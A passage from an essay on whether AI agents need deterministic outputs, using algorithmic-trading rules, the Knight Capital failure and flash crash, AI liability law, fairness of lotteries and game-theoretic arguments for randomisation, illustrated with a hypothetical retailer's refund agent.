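| Pre-trade limits | Block orders outside set prices, sizes and message rates | Block any refund above $500 |
| Execution throttle | Disable a strategy after a set number of repeats until a designated person restarts it | Stop the agent after 20 refunds in an hour |
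| Real-time monitoring | Watch all trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds | Alert staff when refunds rise unexpectedly |
| Kill function | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Cancel all pending refunds |
| Annual self-assessment | Review all algorithms and controls, and have senior management approve the report | Review the agent and its limits every year |

Several of these duties fall on identifiable people. Senior management must designate someone to authorise each deployment or substantial update. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk team that does not report to that trader. A firm that buys its software from a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting the rules.

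One clause is about correctness, in the sense used earlier for agents. It requires a firm's testing methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". A firm that randomises the size of its orders, perhaps because other traders can exploit a predictable algorithm, intends the variation. It could comply by showing that every order stays within the range it chose. A deterministic algorithm with a bug would not comply, even if it repeated the bug consistently.

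Limits work even when nobody can predict the agent's next action. If the retailer caps each refund at $500 and stops the agent after 20 refunds, it can lose at most $10,000 before a member of staff has to check the agent and restart it. This is true whether the agent follows a fixed rule or pays at random. Only the few lines of code that enforce the limits have to be deterministic.

### Which algorithm sent the order

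A trading firm must always be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for an order. Under RTS 6, high-frequency traders must also record the details of every order immediately after sending it and keep the record for five years. Each record includes a code identifying the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and a timestamp in a format that allows for microseconds.

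A companion regulation sets how accurate firms' clocks must be. Without it, records from different firms might not show which firm acted first. If one firm's clock runs ten milliseconds fast, its order may appear to come after a price change that the order caused.

Firms must also run surveillance software that looks for market manipulation and can replay past orders and transactions. This resembles recorded replay more than re-execution, because the software goes through the stored orders without rerunning the algorithms that produced them. The replay therefore works equally well whether those algorithms were stochastic or deterministic.

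The records are much better at showing what an algorithm did than why. The form for an initial trading decision has 28 fields, including the instrument, the price and the quantity, but none for the market data the algorithm used or the reason for its choice. A regulator who wants a reason has to ask the firm, which may need its change records, test results and technical staff to answer.

### Knight Capital and the US market access rule

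The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule (15c3-5) in November 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

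The first enforcement case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how ordinary software lost the firm more than $460 million in one morning.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send those to the market. One SMARS function, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

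In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which still had the old code. The orders started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that it had already filled the parent order.

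In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

The SEC's explanation doesn't involve chance. The seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, so a repeat test of the new code would presumably have passed every time. The same order gave a different result on the eighth server because the result also depended on the software installed there. The fault did more damage because it was consistent. If Power Peg had malfunctioned at random on one order in a hundred, it would have affected about two of the 212 orders.

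Effective limits would have contained the error, whatever its cause. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop further orders. Its unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

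The human checks were also weak. Knight's main risk monitor did not display the limits, so the person watching it had to remember them. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them.

Airlines fixed the A320 fault by reinstalling an earlier version of the software, but a similar step made Knight's problem worse. While SMARS was still sending orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and a kill function would have been more useful than trying to diagnose the fault in a live market.

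The SEC traced the failure back to what Knight had done in 2003 and 2005. Its explanation depends on which code each server held and who had changed it or failed to check it. Rerunning the same code could have confirmed that Power Peg never stopped, but it would not have revealed that the technician missed a server. The change records in RTS 6 are supposed to preserve this kind of history.

The SEC held Knight accountable for the software even though no one there had chosen the trades. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). But the market access rule had been in force for a year before the failure, and Knight's compliance review had concluded that the firm met it. Its chief executive had signed a certificate confirming only that Knight had "processes" in place. A regime that relies on controls instead of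 determinism can fail if nobody tests whether those controls would stop an order.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and then quickly recovered. Regulators concluded that a sale of 75,000 e-minis, a type of futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had triggered the fall. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote in *Crash Cart* that the sale was worth over $4 billion and that sellers were already having difficulty finding buyers.

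According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the seller's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in 20 minutes. The rule, as described, is simple and has no random element. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 9,000 in the next. If other traders then panicked and volume doubled, it would aim to sell 18,000, even if the price was collapsing.

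Anyone who knew the rule and the last minute's volume could have predicted the algorithm's next move. But predicting the crash would also have required knowing how thousands of other traders and programs would respond, and how their responses would feed back into the volume. A minimum price would have paused the selling without anyone having to predict the crash.

Investigators took months to work out what had happened in an event that lasted minutes. The SEC and the CFTC published preliminary findings on 18 May, and Compliance Week reported that they were still pursuing six main working hypotheses and findings. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives 30 September as the date of their final report, 147 days after the event.

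For the preliminary report, the SEC analysed the price, time and volume of trades covering more than 19 billion shares, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). It also had the best buying and selling prices on each exchange for over 7,800 securities, for every millisecond of the day. But such data does not identify the traders, and it leaves out orders that were waiting at worse prices or were cancelled before they could trade.

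No single database held that missing information for the whole market. Each exchange had its own order records, brokers had others, and different regulators oversaw futures and shares. Investigators had to gather these records and combine them. Analysis would have taken some of the five months anyway, but a common record would have let them start it sooner.

Deterministic algorithms would have helped much less. To rerun the crash, investigators would have needed every firm's software, the exact order in which messages arrived, and the reactions of all the human traders. They could have rerun the selling algorithm by itself, but its rule was already easy to understand.

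In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. This database records each order in US-listed shares and options from its origin through any routing, change, cancellation or trade. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020, ten years after the crash. It does not cover futures, so it would not contain the e-mini sale that set off the fall.

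### What ESMA expects of firms that use AI

RTS 6 does not mention AI. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which covers how national supervisors should apply the rules, including to firms that use AI. The briefing is not binding, but it is a good guide to what supervisors will look for.

In its advice on setting limits, ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of trading signals their systems might act on, and whether "deterministic or non-deterministic technologies" generate them. A trading signal is an output, such as a price forecast, that prompts other software to trade. ESMA also mentions neural networks, reinforcement learning and generative AI. Firms therefore have to allow for non-determinism, but ESMA does not suggest banning it.

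Suppose a model recommends how many shares to hold. In tests it never recommends more than 4,000, but the trading software would accept a recommendation of 10,000. The firm should set limits that keep it safe even if the model recommends 10,000. If the recommendation came from a short formula, the firm might be able to prove that the result could never exceed 4,000. Test results can't prove this for a language model, even a deterministic one.

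ESMA also notes that some firms use advanced AI to produce trading signals and traditional software to turn them into orders, much as the retailer could leave the date check to ordinary code.

Firms must retest an algorithm after a "material change", which the briefing interprets as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Examples include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider. A retailer that rents its model would struggle to follow such a rule.

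ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material change that no one has tested. Suppose a firm adjusts an algorithm every week and each adjustment makes a typical order 2% larger. No single change seems to justify new tests, but after a year the orders are 1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8 times as large. If the firm compared each new version with the last tested version, it would see a difference of more than 10% after five weeks. Deterministic algorithms can drift this way as easily as stochastic ones, and so can an agent whose instructions someone edits every few days.

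ESMA goes somewhat further than the regulation on explainability. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers that the algorithms should be explainable, and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's commentary, notes that many AI tools may not be explainable. Whether a tool is explainable enough probably depends on how much detail a supervisor wants. A firm can usually describe what data a neural network uses, what its developers trained it to predict and how well it performs, but often cannot explain a single forecast. Making the network deterministic would not make its forecasts easier to explain, as the aviation regulators' difficulties with frozen networks show.

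The briefing includes a remedy for the fault at Knight. ESMA expects a firm to compare the total of its child orders with the parent order, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop cannot keep trading. It also expects "hard blocks" that traders cannot override on their own. These reminders seem necessary. European supervisors began a review in 2024, two years after a flash crash in Nordic markets, and found that most firms had pre-trade limits, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

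### What FINRA and the FCA have told firms about agents

FINRA first discussed AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In the chapter *GenAI*, FINRA warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace or explain. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

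It suggests steps similar to those in the trading rules. Firms might store prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, record agents' actions, restrict what agents can do, and decide where a human should step in. None of these steps requires an agent to give the same output twice. They would preserve much of what the refund auditor needs, but a log of prompts might not include the full results of tool calls.

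In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post on FINRA's blog, Ruppert acknowledges more openly that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on. This is already a practical concern, since Ruppert reports that brokers are beginning to explore agents that devise and execute trading strategies.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its position in November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). It wants agents to have clear limits (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). It has also reminded firms that legal obligations stay with the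 business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

Some financial bodies have used language closer to the argument for determinism. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, found that even capable models need controls for reliability, consistency, explainability and accountability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail* (2026). FESE (2025), a federation of European exchanges, called auditability and predictability "key considerations" because unpredictable AI output could damage the reputation of the companies that run markets.

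An agent can be consistent and predictable without producing identical output. An exchange may want to know in advance that an agent will stay within certain prices and volumes, and hard limits can ensure this. If the exchange wants to foresee each action, determinism would not be enough, because a deterministic agent can still be unpredictable.

### Where the comparison with language-model agents fails

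Trading rules don't need algorithms to be deterministic because they cap the damage in advance, identify who is responsible, and let investigators check a firm's account against other people's records. Identifying who is responsible is also easy for language-model agents. The retailer could immediately put a named manager in charge of its refund agent and require that manager's approval for every change. The damage caps and the checks against outside records are harder to copy.

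An order to buy or sell has a few features, such as the instrument, price and quantity, that ordinary code can check before the order reaches the market. An agent that deals with a retailer's customers can write almost anything. It might promise a refund that the retailer's policy forbids, or reveal another customer's address, and limiting how many emails it sends would prevent neither. A second language model could read each message first, but the retailer would have to justify its trust in that model as well. The kill function is also less useful here, because nobody can recall an email that the customer has already read.

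The retailer can reduce this problem by making the agent's most consequential actions more like trading orders. If the agent can pay only by submitting an order number and an amount, code can check both. The conversation remains open-ended, but a mistaken sentence can no longer trigger a payment by itself.

Even then, numerical limits catch only mistakes that are large or frequent. The day-45 refund was for $400 and would have passed a $500 cap. A cap also cannot detect a wrong refusal, because the agent pays nothing. Trading rules can allow many poor decisions within the limits because one of their main purposes is to keep markets orderly, and a single bad trade of ordinary size rarely disrupts them. A customer whose valid claim the agent has refused wants to know why, and the retailer's spending limits do not provide the reason.

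Trading firms also have less control over the evidence than the retailer in the refund case. An exchange has its own record of every order it receives, and RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and others. A firm that deleted an embarrassing order from its log would therefore risk being caught. The payment company could confirm that the retailer paid $400, but the policy search failed inside the retailer's systems. If the retailer altered or lost its log, no outside record would show that failure.

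## Responsibility and equal treatment when chance affects a decision

One moral argument for determinism is that chance lets a company escape responsibility, because the company can claim that its model merely happened to do harm. Another is that chance is unfair, because two people with identical claims can get different answers. Both concerns are real, but neither shows that the model itself should be deterministic. A company that lets an agent act by chance is responsible for everything the agent might do. Equal treatment means ignoring irrelevant differences between people, and a deterministic model can still base its decisions on those differences every time.

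### "The model happened to do it"

Suppose a customer's kettle breaks on day 10 and the agent wrongly refuses a refund. The retailer replies that the agent pays nearly all such claims and that this refusal was an unlucky draw. The argument for determinism then has four premises:

1. A company answers only for outcomes it controls.
2. No company controls the result of a random draw.
3. A company should answer for the harm its agent does.
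4. With a deterministic agent, the company controls the outcomes.

Therefore companies should use deterministic agents.

Premise 1 is false if "controls" means choosing each result. The retailer did not choose the refusal, but it chose the model, the temperature and the tools, and it let the agent refuse claims without a human check. Those choices largely set the probability of a wrong refusal. If the agent receives 20,000 valid claims a month and wrongly refuses 1% of them, the retailer should expect about 200 wrong refusals a month. It has accepted those errors, even though it can't predict which customers they will affect. Similarly, a bottling company that knows one bottle in 10,000 will burst can't use chance as an excuse when one does.

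Premise 4 is also doubtful. If a comma in the customer's email made a deterministic agent refuse, the retailer could offer almost the same excuse, because nobody there chose that result or could have foreseen it.

It is harder to blame a company for a harmful act so rare that reasonable testing would miss it. The company may still owe compensation, since it profits from the agent and the victim had no say in the risk. Two equally careless retailers might also run the same agent, and by luck only one of them might harm a customer. Determinism would not remove this luck, because it would still be a matter of chance which retailer received the wording that triggers the fault.

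Courts and legislators have shown little sympathy for the excuse that an AI system acted on its own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a well-known attempt to use it. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

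The California law AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument. The text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, although business groups had feared that the law would keep out relevant evidence about the AI. The retailer could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular refusal, but this would not be very convincing if its own tests had predicted 200 refusals a month.

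Lavy, Munden and colleagues considered English law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. An AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be liable for its acts in the way an employer is liable for an employee's, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary. But a company can be liable for using the AI carelessly. A hospital would probably be liable even if it had used the AI carefully, because it cannot hand its duty to treat patients safely to someone else.

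The UKJT statement is not binding, but its conclusions apply to unpredictable systems. CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the draft defined AI as autonomous technology, a term meant to capture "an unpredictable relationship between the input and output". The drafters still concluded that ordinary law could deal with most of the harm from such systems.

### Dividing responsibility between provider, retailer and customer

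How much of the responsibility falls on each party depends on why the agent's behaviour varied.

| Source of variation | Model provider | Retailer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Trains the model and decides which settings customers can change | Chooses the settings, measures the error rate and limits what a bad draw can do | Normally has no part in it |
| Serving, including rounding and model updates | Controls the batches, hardware and updates | Chooses the provider and retests the agent | Has no part in it |
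| Changed data | Has little part, unless it supplied the data | Maintains the policy text, order records and search tool | Answers for false information they gave |

When a model samples randomly, the retailer usually bears the largest share of responsibility. The provider shapes the model's probabilities, but the retailer decides whether a single draw is enough to refuse a refund. Under the UK statement, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A company that sells a finished refund agent would therefore bear more responsibility than one that sells only a general model.

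The provider's share of the responsibility grows when the variation comes from how it runs the model. If the provider replaces the model without notice and wrong refusals rise from 1% to 5%, the retailer did not cause the change and may not have been able to prevent it. But the retailer knows that providers update their models, so it should have been watching the refusal rate.

Users can bear a larger share of responsibility when they choose the agent themselves. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). English courts can reduce compensation for people who were careless about their own safety. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of a driver who follows an AI's route knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists.

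### What a claimant has to prove

The kettle customer's simplest claim is breach of contract. The customer has to show that the retailer promised a refund in these circumstances and didn't pay it. The reason for the refusal is irrelevant, and so is what the agent would do on a second run.

In a negligence claim, the customer has to prove that the retailer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused damage. The retailer's tests, settings and safeguards are the main evidence of whether it took care, and they can be examined without reproducing the agent's output. Causation is harder to prove. If the agent wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims and reasonable care would have reduced this to 1%, carelessness accounts for four in five wrong refusals, so it probably caused the customer's. If reasonable care would only have reduced the rate to 3%, carelessness accounts for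 two in five, and the customer would probably lose.

Here a non-repeatable output does hinder the claimant, because rerunning a stochastic agent with the missing safeguard in place can't show for certain whether this customer would have received the refund. If every victim in the second example sued separately, the retailer could win every case even though its carelessness caused 40% of the wrong refusals.

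English law relaxes this requirement in limited circumstances. When several careless parties contribute to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient, it may be enough that a party "materially contributed". According to the UK statement, there is no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI, so it might help where both the provider and the retailer were careless.

Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, extends strict liability for defective products to software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, which was the directive's wording until a correction in May 2026. Under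 the old wording, neither this directive nor the one it replaces would have covered a product launched on 9 December.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death, personal injury, damage to property that is not used only for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. According to its preamble, financial loss or discrimination alone does not trigger liability. A wrong refund decision therefore falls outside the directive, however the agent reached it.

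Suppose instead that a company sells a household agent that can operate appliances. One night it turns on an oven for no apparent reason, starting a fire that injures the owner. In later tests with the same instructions, it leaves the oven off. The owner has to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several presumptions make this easier to prove:

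| What the owner establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

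None of these presumptions requires the owner to make the agent repeat its mistake. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, a failure that can't be repeated with the same bottle. A claimant can also show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how an AI system works.

The maker can try to rebut any presumption. It might run the agent 100,000 times, find no second failure and argue that the public can't expect perfection. The owner could partly answer this by citing the preamble, under which a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour". That passage mainly concerns products that learn after sale, so a court would have to decide whether it also covers products that choose by chance.

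Missing records could be a bigger problem for the owner. To obtain evidence, the owner must first show that the claim is plausible. The maker then has to disclose only what it has, which may be nothing if it never kept a log. A missing log creates a presumption of defect only where the law required the product to be able to keep one, and the AI Act's logging duties don't apply yet.

The owner can sue without first working out whether sampling or serving caused the act. If both the agent's maker and the model's maker are liable, the owner can recover the full loss from either, and the companies can then divide the cost. The model's maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished agent. Neither company can use a contract term to limit what it owes the victim.

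The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient.

### Treating like cases alike

Suppose two customers' identical kettles both break on day 10, and the agent refunds one customer and refuses the other. The main wrong is that the retailer has not paid the second customer money it owes, though the difference in treatment also looks unfair. A deterministic agent that refused both customers would treat them alike but make things worse. If both had missed the 30-day limit, the refused customer would not have been denied anything the policy promised.

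Equal treatment matters more in its own right when the rules leave the agent a choice. The retailer might let the agent offer $20 of goodwill credit for a late delivery. If two customers have late deliveries and only one gets the credit, the other can reasonably ask why, even though neither was entitled to it.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They mainly discuss private employers and lenders. In one example, a company wants to hire the best widget makers, and its software picks Jane but not Joe, who is equally good. The software has done its job badly by treating them differently, but the company does not owe applicants a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently.

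Creel and Hellman allow for exceptions where a company has made a promise or invited people to rely on announced criteria. The retailer did this by publishing a refund policy, so the kettle customers have a stronger complaint than Joe. For discretionary decisions such as the goodwill credit, Creel and Hellman consider the objection that a random refusal fails to take a person's interests seriously, and reply that a company can have a good reason to use a lottery, such as a belief that lotteries are fair. A retailer whose agent varies by accident cannot give this reply, because nobody chose the variation.

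Determinism ensures much less equal treatment than it seems to. It guarantees the same answer only when the entire input is the same, and two customers almost never share a name, an order number and every word of an email. A deterministic model could therefore still treat almost any two customers differently.

A deterministic agent might still treat equivalent claims differently. It might pay a customer who writes "The kettle stopped working after a week" and refuse one who writes "After a week the kettle stopped working", and the second customer would get the same arbitrary refusal each time they sent that email. Creel and Hellman note that very small changes to an input can reverse a deep-learning system's classification, possibly because the system relies on patterns that predict well in its training data but make no sense to people.

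Leaving the decision to ordinary code would help here too, because customers with the same recorded facts would get the same answer. But if the model extracts those facts from emails, it might still misread an email, so the retailer should test whether it extracts the same facts when customers word them differently.

### When a lottery is fair

If the retailer has 50 replacement kettles for 200 customers with equal claims, a deterministic agent needs a way to choose who gets one. First come, first served would favour people who happened to read their email early, while a lottery gives everyone a 25% chance.

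Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their case for lotteries on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. In this theory, a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that they get it, perhaps because they need or deserve it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both patients a chance of getting the kidney, which Broome considers the next best thing to getting it.

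Broome extends this to unequal claims. If one patient's claim is only slightly weaker, it seems wrong to give that patient no chance at all. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery. In the version that Jain and colleagues use, a person's chance of winning a single draw is

wᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

where cᵢ is the strength of that person's claim and the sum covers everyone still in the lottery. If two patients' claims are 0.51 and 0.49, based on their chances of surviving with the kidney, they get those same chances of receiving it.

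The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when the claims are very unequal. If two patients have claims of 0.99 and 0.01 to a kidney, one in every hundred such draws would give it to the patient who will almost certainly die anyway. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which settles the clear cases directly and randomises only the close ones. If 200 people apply for 50 places, the 25 with the strongest claims might get places outright, and the next 50 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 25.

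They tested this on Swiss records from 2003, using models that predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year and so had the strongest claim to help. When the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk were selected, an average of 63.3% of them stayed unemployed that long. Putting half the places into a partial lottery reduced the figure by only 0.8 percentage points. The drop was small because the models could not distinguish very well between people near the cut-off.

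The collision-avoidance system ACAS X had no reason to act at random under uncertainty, because it only had to minimise an expected loss. Jain and colleagues are concerned with how mistakes are distributed among people, which an average loss does not capture.

The distribution of mistakes matters most when many organisations make the same ones. Creel and Hellman report that over a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same tool to screen job candidates, and Jain and colleagues cite a later figure of over 60%. Someone the tool misjudges may be shut out of most of an industry. Creel and Hellman see this broad exclusion as the real moral problem, and they argue that it needs a justification even if the tool's criteria are sensible.

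As a remedy, they suggest choosing at random among models that perform about equally well. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model accepts all ten except Juan, and another accepts all ten except Alice. If 20 employers use the first model, Juan gets 20 rejections. If each employer chooses between the two models by a separate coin toss, the chance that all 20 reject him is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Each employer still misses one qualified person, so its selection is no worse than before. The tosses have to be independent, because if a vendor used the same seed for every employer, they would all get the same model and reject the same person.

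Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their argument, because a court should judge each defendant on the facts rather than against other defendants. Ordinary refunds are similar, because the retailer can pay every valid claim and has no reason to hold a lottery.

Random sampling doesn't make an agent's decisions a fair lottery either. Jain and colleagues argue that human inconsistency is no substitute for deliberate randomisation, because bias can concentrate bad outcomes on particular groups and nobody has matched people's chances to the strength of their claims. The same objection applies to a language model, whose token probabilities were never meant to measure the strength of a claim. The model might offer the $20 credit to 30% of customers who write fluent English and 10% of those who don't. Sampling may also favour customers who keep asking. If each request has an independent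 20% chance of success, a customer who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting the credit at least once.

If the retailer can afford credit for only one late delivery in five, it could run a lottery in ordinary code. The code would draw once per delivery, give every eligible customer the same 20% chance and record the result, so that customers could not change it by rewording a request or asking again.

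## When opponents can exploit a predictable agent

Premise 5 is that the benefits of determinism outweigh its drawbacks. The drawbacks are clearest when an agent faces an opponent, such as a fraudster or a rival trader, who can learn what the agent will do and plan around it. Choosing at random limits what the opponent can gain, and some airports and stock exchanges randomise decisions for this reason. But most agents make few decisions of this kind, and language models are bad at choosing at random unless a separate program supplies the random numbers.

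### A guard and two targets

Suppose a guard can protect only one of two buildings each night. A burglar picks one to rob and gets everything in it unless the guard is there. One building holds goods worth 3 and the other goods worth 1, and the owners restock them every day. The table gives the guard's loss for one night.

| | Burglar attacks the larger target | Burglar attacks the smaller target |
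|---|---|---|
| Guard protects the larger target | 0 | 1 |
| Guard protects the smaller target | 3 | 0 |

If the guard always protects the larger target, a burglar who has watched for a few nights will rob the smaller one, and the guard will lose 1 every night. If the guard always protects the smaller target, the nightly loss will be 3. A schedule that switches between them is no better once the burglar has worked it out, because the burglar can still rob whichever target is unguarded.

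A mixed strategy is a rule that picks among actions at random with chosen probabilities. Say the guard protects the larger target with probability q. An attack on the larger target then costs the guard 3(1 − q) on average, and an attack on the smaller one costs q. The burglar will choose whichever is greater, so the guard should make them equal:

3(1 − q) = q, so q = 3/4

The expected loss is now 0.75 wherever the burglar goes, a quarter less than with the best fixed choice. The guard cannot do better against a burglar who also randomises and attacks the larger target a quarter of the time, because the guard then loses 0.75 on average in either position.

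In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that the two sides' best guarantees always meet like this when two players have finitely many actions and one player's loss is the other's gain. This is the minimax theorem:

min over x of max over y of L(x, y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y)

Here x and y are the guard's and the burglar's mixed strategies, and L is the guard's expected loss. With fixed choices, the two sides of the equation differ, because the guard loses 1 if the burglar sees the guard's choice first and 0 if the guard sees the burglar's first. Mixed strategies remove the disadvantage of having an opponent who knows your strategy.

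The guard could publish the figure of 3/4, and an auditor could check it. The guard only has to keep each night's draw secret until the burglar has chosen. A deterministic program with a secret seed would work just as well, because the burglar could not foresee its choices. Determinism is therefore a weakness here only because it often makes an agent easier to predict.

Randomising beats the best fixed routine only if q, the probability of guarding the larger target, is between 2/3 and 1. If the guard tosses a fair coin, the burglar will attack the larger target and take 1.5 a night on average, which is worse for the guard than the fixed routine.

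The retailer has a similar problem with fraud. Suppose its agent pays claims of up to $200 unchecked and sends larger ones to staff. Fraudsters who discover the limit will claim exactly $200. The retailer could instead have staff check a random share, a, of the smaller claims. If a fraudster gains $200 when nobody checks and loses $600 when somebody does, perhaps through a penalty, the expected gain is

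200(1 − a) − 600a = 200 − 800a

Checking a quarter of the claims at random reduces the profit from fraud to zero, even if fraudsters know the figure. Without a penalty, random checks would reduce the gain from each attempt but would never make fraud unprofitable.

### Predicting against an adversary

A deterministic agent does even worse in a simple prediction game. In each round, a program guesses yes or no and an adversary decides the answer. If the program is deterministic and the adversary has a copy, the adversary can run the copy to see the next guess, then choose the opposite. The program will be wrong in every round, however sophisticated it is.

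Over 1,000 rounds of yes-or-no predictions against an adversary, either "always yes" or "always no" will be right at least 500 times. A program that tosses a fair coin after the adversary has committed to an answer will be wrong about 500 times, whatever the adversary does. Better methods adjust the probabilities to favour whichever of the two rules has done better so far. Over 1,000 rounds, they are guaranteed to make, on average, at most about 19 more mistakes than the better rule. No deterministic method can offer a comparable guarantee.

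This is a worst case, in which an opponent looks up the forecast and does the opposite. Forecasts don't affect the weather, and most of the retailer's customers don't try to prove its forecasts wrong.

### When a deterministic policy is enough

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. If the agent can observe everything relevant and nobody is adapting to its policy, some deterministic policy is optimal. This is a standard result for problems with finitely many situations and actions. Each action has an expected value, and choosing at random yields an average of those values, which cannot exceed the highest. If looking up an order is worth 10 and replying at once is worth 8, doing each half the time is worth 9 on average. For the same reason, the collision-avoidance system ACAS X does not need to choose at random.

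Randomness can help even without an opponent if the agent cannot see its whole situation and has no memory. Suppose a robot starts at one end of a corridor whose exit is in the middle, and the two ends look identical. If its rule is "go right", it gets out at once from the left end but pushes against the wall forever at the right end. If it picks a direction at random each time, it gets out after two attempts on average. A robot with memory can do better without randomness by going right and then, if that fails, going left, which takes 1.5 attempts on average. Most language-model agents have this kind of memory, since their context includes what they have already tried.

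A limit on average cost can also be a reason to randomize. Suppose a staff check costs the retailer $5 and the budget allows an average of $1.50 per claim. If all claims look alike, a deterministic rule based only on the claim itself must check either none of them or all of them, which would exceed the budget. Checking each claim with probability 0.3 would cost $1.50 per claim on average. The retailer could also meet the budget deterministically by checking the first three of every ten claims, but a fraudster who worked out the count could avoid the checks.

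### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

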